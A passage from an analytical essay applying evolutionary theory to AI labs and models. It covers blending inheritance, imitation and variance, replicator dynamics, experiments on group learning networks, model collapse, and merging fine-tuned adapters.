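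Jenkin's arithmetic contains an error. Ten thousand survivors form 5,000 pairs, so each pair needs 200 offspring, not 100, to produce the next million. With 200, the unusual animal's descendants at least double in number each generation, while each descendant's advantage halves. The trait therefore disappears as a distinct type but leaves the population's average slightly higher, and if similar novelties keep arising, the average can keep rising. Jenkin was wrong that blending stops selection altogether, but it does destroy variation very quickly.

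### Why averaging two parents halves the variance

Let x and y be the amounts by which two parents differ from the population average in some trait. Under blending, their child differs from it by (x + y)/2. Among the children, the variance is

E[(x + y)²/4] = (E[x²] + E[y²] + 2E[xy])/4

E[x²] and E[y²] both equal the parents' variance, V. If parents pair at random, x and y are independent, so E[xy] is zero. The children's variance is therefore (V + V)/4 = V/2. Five generations of this leave 1/32 of the original variance, or about 3%, and ten leave about 0.1%.

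Variance falls more slowly when similar parents pair. If the correlation between parents is r, the variance falls from V to V(1 + r)/2 in one generation. If r stays at 0.5, 75% of the variance remains after one generation and 24% after five. Variance falls faster with more parents, because averaging N random parents leaves a variance of V/N.

A population that blends can stay varied only if new differences replace the half of its variation that blending removes in every generation. Half of its variation is then new, a quarter is one generation old, and less than a thousandth is ten or more generations old. Selection has to act on a difference almost as soon as it appears, which rules out the slow accumulation of small improvements that Yudkowsky described.

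Jenkin accepted that his objection would fail if all of an animal's descendants kept its peculiarity in full, however little of its blood they had. In that case, he agreed, they would replace the old type "with wonderful rapidity". He thought this contrary to ordinary experience, but Gregor Mendel's experiments on crossing showed that hereditary factors do pass on intact. According to *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*, Fisher realised as an undergraduate in the 1910s that this removed Darwin's problem.

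A small example shows the difference. Half of a population has a trait (value 1) and half lacks it (value 0). Each child has two random parents.

| | Value 0 | Value ½ | Value 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Children that average both parents | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.125 |
| Children that take the trait whole from one parent | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0.25 |

Even with whole inheritance, a population can lose variation by chance. If each of n new models copies one of n old ones at random, two new models have the same parent with probability 1/n, and the expected variance falls by that proportion. The loss is negligible among a million animals, but among ten labs it is 10% a round, which leaves less than half the variance after seven rounds.

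### Which kinds of AI copying blend

Most ways of passing traits between models can do either, depending on the trait and on how developers use them.

| Channel | When it blends | When it passes traits on whole |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Developers average several models' weights | Developers copy one model, or keep several intact and send each request to the most suitable one |
| Outputs | A student learns the same skill from several teachers, or moves part of the way towards one | A student learns each skill from a different teacher and copies it fully |
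| Recipes | A lab compromises between its own setting and a rival's | A lab adopts or rejects a complete technique |
| Staff | Old and new colleagues settle on a middle course | A recruit introduces a complete practice |

If one teacher refuses a certain kind of request 90% of the time and another refuses it 10% of the time, a student that learns equally from both should refuse about half the time. If the student instead learns programming from one teacher and law from the other, it can closely resemble each teacher in that teacher's subject. Merging four models by averaging their weights shrinks a change found in only one parent to a quarter of its size. The change's effect on behaviour may shrink by more or less than that. Gilestro found that averaging can dilute specialist skills that survive when developers keep the parents separate.

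A trait can also look blended when its components are copied whole. A model's test score depends on many techniques, just as a person's height depends on many genes. If the best lab uses eight techniques that a rival lacks, and the rival adopts four of them, the rival's score might rise about halfway to the leader's. But the rival has copied each of the four techniques whole and can combine them with its own ideas. The variance in scores falls as it would under blending, but selection can still act on each technique.

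### When labs move towards the average

Some mathematical work on AI evolution leaves out copying between rivals. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models programs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing each line receives. If fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a line like itself, average fitness approaches the highest value any line can reach. But each program in the model has only one parent, and programs cannot communicate or adapt their designs to those of other AIs, so applying such results to today's labs requires adding imitation.

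In the simplest version, each lab closes a fraction c of its gap to the average in every period, where c is the imitation rate. It then adds an innovation of its own, which may help or harm. The innovations average zero, have a variance of σ², and are independent of one another. If a lab starts at a distance d from the average, copying reduces the distance to (1 − c)d. Variance depends on squared distances, so from one period to the next it changes like this:

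V′ = (1 − c)²V + σ²

The variance settles where copying removes as much as innovation adds. Setting V′ equal to V and solving gives

V = σ²/(1 − (1 − c)²)

| Imitation rate c | Variance at equilibrium | Share of it that is new each period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.26σ² | 19% |
| 0.25 | 2.29σ² | 44% |
| 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 75% |
| 0.9 | 1.01σ² | 99% |
| 1 | σ² | 100% |

(These figures are for many labs. With n labs, multiply them by (n − 1)/n, because the innovations also move the average.)

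Variance approaches equilibrium faster when labs imitate each other faster. If labs start with a variance of 10σ² and copy at a rate of 0.5, the variance falls to 3.5σ² after one period, 1.88σ² after two and 1.47σ² after three. Without copying, it would keep growing by σ² every period.

Copying can therefore cut variation sharply, though the variation present just after labs innovate is never less than what innovation supplies in one period. But if customers switch models more slowly than labs copy, most of the differences will be gone before they affect which lab grows.

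### When labs copy the leader

A lab usually wants to match its best rival, not the average one. Suppose five labs, A to E, have trait values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each unit of the trait adds 0.1 to a lab's relative growth, which is its growth divided by the average. In one round of copying, each lab closes half its gap to Lab E.

| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab D | Lab E | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
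| Trait before copying | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Relative growth | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1 | |
| Trait after copying | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Relative growth | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1 | |

Before copying, selection between the labs would raise the average trait, weighted by lab size, by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 per period. Afterwards it would add only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so copying has removed three quarters of the effect of selection between labs. Copying has also raised the average by one point, as much as five periods of selection at the original rate would have.

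Labs stay more varied for a time if each one copies the leader's trait either completely or not at all. Suppose each lab has a 50% chance of adopting the value 5 and otherwise keeps its current value. The expected average again rises to 4, but the expected variance is 1.7 instead of 0.5. After a second round, the expected variance is about 1.0, compared with 0.125 when every lab moves halfway. Without innovation, both kinds of copying eventually bring every lab to 5.

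With innovation, the variance settles at the same level as when labs copied the average. Every lab moves the same fraction of the way toward a single point, so the differences between labs shrink by the same factor wherever that point is. But the average now rises each period by c times the leader's lead over the average. If innovations follow a bell curve, the best of five labs is typically about 1.16 standard deviations above the average. The next table uses this figure for five labs of equal size, with σ² = 1 and the same effect of the trait on growth.

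| Imitation rate | Variance between labs | Rise per period from selection between labs | Rise per period from copying the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.21 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 1.05 |

When labs copy slowly, the growth of the better labs changes the trait more than imitation does. Faster copying makes the trait improve faster overall, but then which labs grow has little effect.

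### Selection between labs and selection among recipes

Copying a successful lab weakens selection between labs because it makes them more alike. It is also a form of selection among recipes, because successful labs' techniques are copied more often. In the five-lab example, no lab closed or lost customers during the round of copying, but Lab E's techniques still spread at the expense of its rivals'.

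Copying counts as selection only if a recipe's results affect how often labs adopt it. If labs copied rivals at random, recipes would still spread and disappear, but only by chance. If every lab moved towards the average, differences would shrink without any recipe gaining an advantage. Either process could reduce the variance between labs as much as copying the leader would, so greater similarity between labs does not by itself show that they are selecting good recipes.

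Under one set of assumptions, imitation matches natural selection exactly. In *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (working paper 1996, journal article 1998), the economist Karl Schlag models people who repeatedly choose between options with uncertain payoffs. After each round, everyone sees one other person's choice and its result, and nobody remembers earlier rounds. Schlag looks for switching rules that never reduce the expected payoff, whatever the options are worth. Under all such rules, people switch only to an option they have seen someone else use, because an unseen option might be the worst available. The best rule is never to copy someone who did worse, and to copy someone who did better with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

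To apply this to labs, let pᵢ be the share of labs that use recipe i, πᵢ the recipe's average payoff, and π̄ the average payoff over all labs. Payoffs range from α to ω, and a lab that sees a better result than its own copies it with probability equal to the difference between the two payoffs divided by ω − α.

1. Labs with recipe j observe labs with recipe i at a rate of pᵢpⱼ, and the reverse happens equally often.
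2. Some switch from j to i and some from i to j. The net movement to i is pᵢpⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ)/(ω − α).
3. Adding up the movements from every other recipe gives the new share of recipe i:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + pᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)/(ω − α)

This is a discrete form of the replicator equation, which describes how types that reproduce at different rates change in frequency. A recipe behaves like one of these types, gaining share in proportion to its advantage over the average.

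Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 10 and three recipes are in use.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | 2 | 5 | 8 | |
| Share of labs before | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Share of labs after one round | 51% | 34.5% | 14.5% | 3.905 |

The variance of the payoffs before the round is 4.05, and their average rises by 4.05/10 = 0.405, as Fisher's theorem requires. The number of labs and their sizes stay the same throughout.

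Schlag's proof applies to a large population over a limited number of rounds. Only a few labs train frontier models, so one lab's decision can change a recipe's share by ten or twenty percentage points. Actual shares will therefore depart from the smooth equation, sometimes by a lot.

### How imitation can choose the wrong recipe

A simpler rule, copying whoever did better, can lead everyone to the worse option. Schlag shows that the rule fails because it cannot separate luck from quality. Suppose a safe recipe always scores 3, while a risky one scores 10 40% of the time and 0 otherwise. The risky recipe has the better average, 4. But when labs using different recipes compare scores, the safe recipe has the higher score 60% of the time. More labs switch to the safe recipe than away from it, and eventually they all use it.

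Under Schlag's proportional rule, the probability of switching also depends on the size of the win. A safe lab that meets a risky one switches with probability 0.4 × 7/10 = 0.28, and a risky lab that meets a safe one switches with probability 0.6 × 3/10 = 0.18, so the risky recipe, which is the better one, spreads.

Labs that follow whichever model tops a ranking come closer to using the simpler rule, and they rarely hear about rivals' failed training runs. If they saw only the risky recipe's successes, it would appear to score 10 every time, and they would adopt it even if it were worse than the safe one on average. Imitation among labs can therefore favour a recipe because it is reliable or because its failures are well hidden, as well as because it is good.

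The match with the replicator equation also depends on what other labs do. Ania points out that Schlag's main result concerns a game against nature, in which an option's payoff does not depend on how many people choose it. Labs compete for the same customers, so a recipe may become less profitable as rivals adopt it. Labs also combine imitation with their own experiments, and *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* finds that in certain games even a small chance of using a different learning rule can lead a population to a different outcome. The replicator equation therefore shows that imitation can act as selection, but it is a poor basis for forecasting which recipe will win.

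### Nelson and Winter on imitation between firms

Economists have long studied industries in which firms grow at different rates and copy one another. The best-known treatment is *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), by Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. They use the word "routines" for a firm's established ways of working, including its technology, investment rules and methods of looking for improvements.

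*Theorizing About Economic Change* (Nelson, 1995) compares routines to genes and firms to organisms, but adds that firms are not stuck with their routines the way organisms are with their genes. A profitable technique therefore spreads both when the firms that use it expand and when other firms adopt it.

Winter (1983), in *Schumpeterian Competition in Alternative Technological Regimes*, separates selection from other change in much the same way as the Price equation. Selection is the change that would result if firms grew at different rates but kept their routines fixed. The rest comes from firms changing their routines, which he calls search. If the five labs grow at their original rates and close half the gap to Lab E in the same period, the weighted average rises from 3 to 4.1. Selection accounts for 0.2 of the 1.1-point rise and search for 0.9.

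Search in Winter's sense includes both imitation and original research, which have opposite effects on variation. For AI, it is better to count separately the growth of labs, the adoption of existing recipes, and the invention of new ones. The growth of labs measures selection between labs, adoption guided by results measures selection among recipes, and invention supplies the differences that both kinds of selection act on. Counting only which labs gained market share would miss most of the change in the example.

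Evidence from other industries suggests that copying seldom makes firms identical. Nelson cites a large body of research on the considerable, lasting differences between firms in the same industry. He also describes models in which productivity rises partly because better technologies displace worse ones. As in the five-lab example, this effect is stronger when firms differ widely than when most of them already use the best technology. But factories and patents may slow imitation in other industries more than anything slows it in AI, so the lasting differences there are only weak evidence that AI labs will stay different.

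### When copying discourages innovation

The equilibrium formula assumes a fixed supply of innovation, but copying can change that supply. Winter notes that a technological leader has little to gain from imitation, whereas a laggard can catch up quickly and knows in advance that the method works. If rivals copy an expensive discovery within weeks, a lab has less reason to pay for the next one. Suppose the imitation rate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and labs respond by cutting research enough to halve σ². The variance then falls from 1.33 to 0.51 times the original σ², which is below the minimum possible with a fixed supply of innovation.

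Faster imitation could also increase innovation, since a lab that loses its lead must innovate again to regain it. Nelson describes a model by Silverberg, Dosi and Orsenigo in which firms learn by using a new technology and some of what they learn leaks to competitors. An early user can win only if it learns fast and competitors don't get most of the benefit. Whether faster imitation reduces innovation in AI therefore depends on how long a lead lasts and how much a lab can earn from it in that time.

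### Copying errors and deliberate differences

Copies are often inexact. If copying errors add an independent variance of τ² each period, the equilibrium variance becomes (σ² + τ²)/(1 − (1 − c)²). When the errors are as large as the innovations (τ² = σ²) and the imitation rate c is 0.5, the variance is 2.67σ², twice the 1.33σ² under exact copying. Selection can build only on the errors that later models inherit.

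Copying errors add no variation if they all shift the copies in the same direction. Gilestro trained small models on their predecessors' outputs and found that the errors depended on the kind of model. The sequence models gave some probability to things absent from their training data, while an image model concentrated on the most common kinds of image. The copies would all shift together if every lab's copying method had the same bias.

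Labs may also keep some differences on purpose. When two models are interchangeable, customers can choose the cheaper one, so both labs have to cut their prices. A lab can avoid this by specialising in a trait that some customers value. Suppose ten labs serve two groups of customers, one worth $60 million a year and the other $40 million, and the labs serving each group divide its revenue equally. With six labs in the larger market and four in the smaller, each earns $10 million. If one lab leaves the smaller market for the larger, it earns only $8.6 million, while the three that remain earn $13.3 million each. A lab that copies the most profitable labs will then move back to the smaller market, so imitation preserves the difference between the two groups of labs.

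This should preserve differences in traits that customers notice and disagree about, such as tone or how readily a model refuses. It does little to preserve differences in cost or accuracy, because almost everyone prefers a cheap and accurate model.

### Traits that nobody observes

A lab cannot deliberately copy a trait it does not know about. Suppose labs start out identical and innovate equally in two traits, one visible to rivals and one hidden. If they copy the visible trait at a rate of 0.5 and never copy the hidden one, the variance among labs after ten periods is about 1.33σ² for the visible trait and 10σ² for the hidden one. This could help explain why labs' models seem to have converged more in test scores than in conduct under pressure, although the evidence for that difference is weak.

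Selection between labs can have the most effect on a trait that attracts customers but that rivals fail to notice, because rivals would not even out the difference by copying it. Flattery might be such a trait, if rival labs saw that a flattering model was popular but not why.

Hidden traits can still spread if labs copy something else that contains them, such as the leader's weights or its whole recipe. Biologists call this hitchhiking. Imitation can then make a trait universal even if, like the cheap model's overused phrase, it did nothing to make the original model popular.

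### Weaknesses that every lab shares

In Schlag's model the population converges on the best option "among those initially present", which may be a poor one. If all five labs' models fail at the same kind of task, no lab has a better method to copy and none gains customers by avoiding the failure. Some of the 3.3% of questions that all 15 leading models failed may expose weaknesses of this kind.

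Only innovation can remove a shared weakness, and copying may make that innovation less likely. Suppose ten labs pursue independent ideas and each has a 10% chance per period of finding a solution. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If they all pursue the same idea, the chance is 10%. But once one lab has the solution, copying spreads it quickly to the others, provided they can see that it works.

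Copying can also create a shared weakness. If Lab B was better than Lab E at some minor task, and B replaced its own methods with E's to gain a higher overall score, the better method would disappear from use. In Gilestro's simulations, a population that adopted its own impoverished output as its standard never recovered the items it had lost. Lab B could recover its method if it had stored its old weights and training code, but someone would first have to notice that the earlier model was better at the task.

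## Experiments on groups and model populations that copy one another

Copying can spread a good method or a mediocre one, depending partly on how quickly people give up their own ideas for someone else's. Researchers cannot work out how quickly people do this by calculation alone, so they have set up groups that differ only in how freely their members copy and compared the results. Earlier studies used people and simple simulated agents, and some recent ones use AI models.

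### Fast and slow learners

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organisation with 50 members and 30 yes-or-no questions about the world. Members start with random beliefs, and the organisation starts with no official view on anything. Two things then happen in every period:

1. Wherever a member disagrees with the official view, the member switches to it with a fixed probability, the learning rate.
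2. The organisation finds the members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its official view, and tends to adopt what most of them believe.

Nobody in the simulation can check the facts directly. All improvement comes from copying, which spreads false beliefs along with true ones and stops once everyone agrees.

Averaged over 80 runs, organisations whose members learned slowly ended up with more accurate beliefs. An organisation can learn only from members who disagree with it, and fast learners stop disagreeing too soon. Accuracy was highest when the organisation learned quickly from members who were slow to conform. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average learning rate.

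Before everyone agreed, the slow learners in that mixture supplied most of the new knowledge, but the fast learners gained most from it, so no individual had an obvious reason to learn slowly. A lab that develops its own approach while its rivals copy the leader may be in the same position as the slow learners.

New staff could also restore variety. When members learned fast, moderate turnover improved the official view, although recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. March then let the facts change, giving each answer a 2% chance of flipping per period. With fixed membership, the official view eventually became no better than guesswork, because everyone agreed and nobody could correct it. Giving each member a 10% chance of being replaced prevented this. March warns that turnover works much less well if recruits already share the official view, so AI labs may not gain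 much variety by hiring from one another.

A second model in the same paper suggests why a lab might choose to be different. In it, the results of ten labs all follow the same bell curve, so each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one lab copies proven methods, and this raises its average by a fifth of a standard deviation but halves its spread, its chance of coming first falls to about 4%. If it instead keeps its old average and takes risks that widen its spread by half, its chance rises to about 18%. Copying is safer for a lab that only needs to avoid coming last.

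### When everyone can see the best solution

In many problems, a solution that no small change can improve may still be far from the best. Researchers picture such a problem as a landscape, where each point is a possible solution and its height is the solution's quality. Someone who accepts only small improvements will climb the nearest hill and stop at the top, even if another hill is higher.

Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated agents searching a landscape with many hills. Each agent copied its best-performing contact if that contact had a better solution, and otherwise tried a small change of its own. A group in which every agent could see all the others did better at first than one in which agents saw only their neighbours, because good solutions spread at once. It did worse in the long run, because all the agents had gathered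 on one hill before any had found a higher one.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested this prediction on 180 people with training in statistics. In each of eight trials, two groups of 10 or 20 worked on the same problem, such as choosing which of 14 variables to use to predict a company's weekly sales. That problem has 16,384 possible answers. Over 15 rounds, each participant either changed one variable or copied someone else's model. Participants in one group saw the group's four best models, while those in the other saw the models of four fixed neighbours.

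After one round, the average model in the fully connected groups was 69% better than in the less connected groups. By the end, the less connected groups had a better average model and a better top model in all eight trials, and their top models were 20% better on average. They found the best possible answer in four trials, while the fully connected groups never did. People in both kinds of group experimented equally often, but those in the less connected groups experimented with more varied models. The software did not let anyone keep a worse model to explore further, so the experiment closely matched Lazer and Friedman's assumptions. People who can accept a temporarily worse model may suffer less from copying.

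### Combining ideas that developed apart

Technologies often combine parts that developed separately. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) modeled this with a game in which 144 students mixed ingredients to make a remedy for a virtual virus. Good mixtures unlocked new ingredients along two separate paths. After the third step on each path, further progress required ingredients from both.

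Students played in groups of six for 72 turns. In 12 groups, everyone saw all the others' results. The other 12 groups were each split into three pairs. Partners saw only each other's results for the first 36 turns, and then the members of each pair took turns visiting other pairs.

| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the third step on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
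| Reached the third step on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Reached both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that reached both third steps combined them. The fully connected groups scored higher early on but found their best remedy after only 35 turns on average. When someone discovered a useful ingredient, others adopted it within two turns in almost 70% of cases. After that, almost no one switched to the other path, which meant accepting a lower score for a while.

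Isolation did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs had happened to follow the same path. Isolation also had few drawbacks in this game, because players could reproduce a result after seeing it once. Derex and Boyd expect that small isolated groups outside the laboratory would lose skills and invent more slowly, so an intermediate amount of contact is probably best.

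### Experiments in which better-connected groups won

Mason and Watts (2012), in *Collaborative learning in networks*, reached the opposite conclusion. In 256 web-based experiments with groups of 16 people, networks that spread information quickly did "unambiguously better". Later researchers have proposed several explanations for the conflicting results.

Derex and Boyd attribute the difference in results to the task. Mason and Watts's participants could jump between any two points on the map they searched, so a group stuck on a low hill could escape in one move. In the remedy game, players could make the best mixtures only after earlier discoveries. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008), in *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, also found that the best network depends on the problem. Groups with local cliques did better on problems that required broad exploration, and groups with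 more long-range links did better on problems that required less.

Another explanation is that people choose whom to copy in different ways. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, simulated 100 agents in ten different networks. When agents copied the best performer among three contacts, groups did better in slow networks. When they copied the most common solution among the three, groups did better in fast networks, because a new solution had to appear several times before it could spread. Copying the most common solution also led to better solutions in every network. Mason and Watts's participants seem to have followed a similar rule, since they were disproportionately likely to copy a solution that several contacts shared.

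A network's effect also depends on what its members share. *Copy or collaborate?* (Akçakır, Lang and Lamberson, 2025) simulated agents that could either copy a contact's solution or ask what that contact would try next from the agent's own position. Slow networks did better when agents mostly copied, and fast ones did better when they mostly asked. On hard problems, the best solution found by groups that only copied was worse than the best found by the same agents working alone, though copying raised the average member's score. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015), which studied people, found that tightly clustered networks led members to collect more varied information but propose less varied theories.

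In at least one way, AI labs resemble the groups that did worse when connected, since they try to match whichever model leads the rankings. But a researcher who changes employer or reads a rival's paper can apply a borrowed idea to a different problem, which is closer to asking a contact for advice. Frequent contact between labs could therefore help research, even while copying finished models makes them converge.

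### Models retrained on their own outputs

If developers train each new model only on text or images generated by the previous one, the models get worse over the generations, which is called model collapse. Rare material disappears first, because any finite sample of a model's output will miss some of it, and the next model cannot learn what the sample lacks.

Gilestro showed this with a small image-generating network. It first learned from thirty kinds of handwritten digit (ten digits, each in three stroke thicknesses), some of them rare. A fresh copy then learned only from the first one's drawings, and so on. After fifteen generations, the network drew only one blurred shape. When about 10% of each generation's training images were real, all thirty kinds survived.

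To find out how much real data is enough, Gilestro used a simulation in which a model is just a list of items, such as facts or skills, with a probability for each. One generation has three steps:

1. Draw n samples from the parent's list.
2. Add m samples of real data.
3. Set the child's probabilities to the frequencies in the combined samples.

Diversity, H, is the chance that two random draws give different items. Four equally common items have a diversity of 0.75, for example, and a single item has a diversity of 0. Without real data, H falls by a fraction 1/n per generation on average, just as variety falls when a few labs copy one another at random. With real data it settles at

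H = H* × m(2n + m − 1)/(n + 2nm + m²)

where H* is the diversity of the real data. When real samples are a small minority, this is close to H* × 2m/(2m + 1), which does not contain n at all. The table applies the full formula to two sizes of training set.

| Real samples per generation | Real share with 200 inherited samples | Diversity kept | Real share with 2 million inherited samples | Diversity kept |
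|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 67% | 0.00005% | 67% |
| 10 | 4.8% | 95% | 0.0005% | 95% |
| 100 | 33% | 99% | 0.005% | 99.5% |

The number of real samples matters far more than their share of the data. A larger inherited sample dilutes the real data but loses less diversity by chance, and the two effects cancel. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing too much genetic variety, whatever its size.

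Overall diversity can stay high while rare items disappear. An item with frequency p appears among m real samples with a probability of about 1 − e^(−mp). Ten real samples preserve 95% of overall diversity, but an item that makes up one in 10,000 real examples will be among those ten in only about one generation in 1,000. With 10,000 samples, it has a 63% chance of appearing in each generation, and with 30,000 it has a 95% chance. The topics that the real data cover also matter. When Gilestro divided 1,000 items into ten topics and drew all the real data from one topic, about half of that topic's rare items survived. Spreading the same amount of real data over all ten topics saved only 7% of them.

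### Evidence on real data from other studies

Gilestro cites several studies of trained models that support counting examples. Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found that the number of real samples predicts collapse better than their proportion. Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models were trained on twenty times as much text as the smallest.

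Collapse is also easier to avoid when developers keep their old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's outputs to a growing pool instead of replacing the earlier data. After ten generations, real data made up only a tenth of the pool, but the models had not collapsed. The number of real examples had stayed the same while their share fell, so the result fits Gilestro's rule. Keeping old data is also closer to what AI companies can do, since they can store the human text they have already collected.

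Other results are less reassuring. Garg and colleagues (2025) calculated that some simple statistical models need about 60% real data for the best results. Gilestro attributes the difference to what is measured. Garg's team counts errors on every sample equally, while the simulation tracks which items survive. Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) showed that if any fixed share of the training data is synthetic, larger training sets cannot fully close the gap to a model trained on real data. Gilestro's own networks also did not match the simulation exactly. The image network needed about 10% real data where the simulation needed 5%, and a network that generates sequences kept improving as its share of real data rose. The exact figure of 95% from ten examples should therefore not be applied to a commercial language model.

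### Combining specialist models

Gilestro also tested merging by training three copies of a small Qwen model, one each on list puzzles, string puzzles and arithmetic, and then averaging their adapters. Over five training runs, the merged model answered 65% of questions correctly, compared with 59% for the best specialist. Merging raised the score from 81% to 87% for a larger Qwen model and from 61% to 66% for a model from another developer. The merged model was also the only one competent at all three kinds of task. Sexual reproduction is known to have the same advantage, because it can combine useful traits from different parents in one child.

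A merging method that first removes changes on which the parents conflict clearly outperformed the small Qwen model's best specialist. Plain averaging outperformed that specialist in four of five runs, which could be chance. On harder tasks, averaging lost its advantage. The larger Qwen model's merged version scored 41%, the same as its best specialist, while keeping the specialists separate and sending each question to the right one scored 50%.

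Merging failed when the parent models had learned conflicting answers to the same question. Gilestro trained pairs of image classifiers to give different labels to the same pictures. As the share of classes with conflicting labels rose, the merged model's accuracy fell from 97% to 3%. Training the parents separately did no harm by itself. Two classifiers that had each forgotten half of the classes scored about 50% alone and 95.5% when merged, even after training apart for 6.4 times as long as their original training.

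Gilestro then checked whether developers could predict such failures. Across 39 pairs of language models, the damage from merging correlated at 0.45 with how often the two parents disagreed on the same questions. The similarity of their weight changes barely predicted the damage once the sample included pairs that shared training data without conflicting. Gilestro concludes that the unit of inheritance in these populations is a convention, meaning a way of answering a class of questions, more than a fact or a set of weights.

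### Six generations of language models

The longest experiment followed three lineages of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. In every generation, each lineage learned one new skill, such as answering science questions or working out what a pronoun refers to. Each child started from its parent's adapter and trained on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of earlier ones. The lineages learned the same six skills in different orders, so in early generations each had skills that the others lacked. Gilestro varied the rule for merging and ran each version three times.

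| Rule | Final accuracy over the six skills |
|---|---|
| Never merge | 0.796 |
| Merge for three generations, then stop | 0.793 |
| Merge only when the result beats the unmerged parent | 0.792 |
| Always merge with the lineage's own ancestor from three generations earlier | 0.66 |
| Always merge with a current model from another lineage | 0.27 |

Lineages that always merged with their contemporaries kept up with the others for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. Lineages that could reject a merge led at first, scoring 0.68 against 0.60 for those that never merged, but they lost that lead and by the end were rejecting every merge. A single model that learned all six skills in turn scored 0.80, so exchanging skills helped the lineages learn faster but did not make them better.

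The collapse seems to be caused by something that builds up over the generations, either the age of the adapters or the number of skills they hold. The experiment could not separate the two. Gilestro first suspected conflicting conventions, because one skill required answers of "yes" or "no" and another required "1" or "2". But when the lineages learned those two skills last, the collapse began before the conflict arose.

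None of these runs included natural selection, because every lineage had exactly one successor. Gilestro repeated some runs with a simple form of selection, replacing the worst lineage after each generation with a copy of the best. Average accuracy rose sooner but ended at the same level as before, 0.804 without merging and 0.793 with optional merging.

This is weak evidence that selection makes little difference in general. Every lineage was going to learn every skill anyway, so a lineage with more descendants could only spread its skills earlier. The experiment also had only three lineages, one small base model and three runs of each version. It does show, as the calculations for rapid copying suggested, that selection between lineages has little effect when all of them acquire the same abilities in another way.

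Selection mattered more in a separate simulation, in which 60 agents evolved for 80 generations on a landscape with many hills. The population came close to the best solution when the simulation combined selection for true performance, exchange between agents and a rule that protected unusual agents. Without that rule, the agents became alike too early and reached a worse solution. When Gilestro scored agents only on how well they agreed with one another, the agents converged on a wrong answer. This result follows directly from the scoring rule, but developers who use one AI model to grade another face a similar risk, because the graders may share the mistakes of the models they grade.

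### What applies to competing labs

The merging results apply to people who merge open-weight models and to a lab that combines versions of its own. They have little direct bearing on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which cannot average their weights with a rival's because they lack access to the rival's weights. Lineages that could test what they borrowed and reject it did not collapse. Labs can do the same, so the collapse to 0.27 should not be read as a forecast for an industry in which companies copy one another.

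Conflicting conventions are also a problem in distillation. For example, a student model whose two teachers have opposite refusal habits cannot fully match both, so its developers have to choose between the teachers or accept a mixture.

A general collapse among rival labs looks unlikely, because they have large stores of human text and can automatically check many answers in mathematics and programming. Rare knowledge is more at risk, particularly when it can't be checked automatically, such as knowledge of a language with few speakers online. Copying between labs does not preserve this knowledge if none of the copied outputs contain it.

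Labs that remain different can act as one another's backups. In Gilestro's simulation, if each of N models keeps a rare item with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between what they keep, the chance that at least one still has it is

ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)^N)

Suppose five labs each have a 30% chance of keeping some rare skill. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one lab keeps it is 83%. If the labs have copied one another so much that their outcomes have a correlation of 0.8, that chance falls to 41%, not much better than the 30% for a single lab.

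## Whether some models leave more descendants, and who decides

A rare skill that survives in one lab's models will spread again only if those models leave descendants. Open-weight models clearly meet Lewontin's third condition, unequal reproduction. In Lambert and Brand's data, Alibaba's Qwen family rose from 1% to 69% of new derivatives in 25 months, so the ratio of new Qwen derivatives to all others grew about 220-fold, or 24% a month.

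Godfrey-Smith's version of the conditions requires that Qwen's inherited traits caused this growth, which is harder to show. Alibaba released models in many sizes, which gives developers more to build on even if no single model is better than its rivals. Computing power, distribution deals and a familiar brand can also raise a model's numbers, regardless of its own traits.

### What reproduction means in practice

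People can prolong a model's life or give it descendants in at least four ways.

| What happens to the model | Who decides | What to count | What else could raise the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its provider keeps it in service | The provider | Time in service and amount of use | A default place in a popular product |
| Developers fine-tune it | The lab or outside developers | Derivatives that people use | The number of sizes on offer |
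| Other labs distil it | Those labs | Students trained on its outputs | Cheap or poorly guarded access |
| Its lab pays for a successor | Executives and investors | Successors built with its weights, outputs or methods | The lab's money and chips |

A model that stays in service is surviving rather than reproducing, but others have more time to build on it. The four counts can give different results. For example, a provider may retire a popular model because it is expensive to run, yet train the replacement on its outputs, which leaves the old model with a descendant but no users. A count should also cover more than one generation, because offspring may be unable to reproduce, as happened with Hintze's fast-copying mutant.

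### Separating a model's traits from its owner's advantages

Suppose two companies each release two models, and only the first company also sells popular office software.

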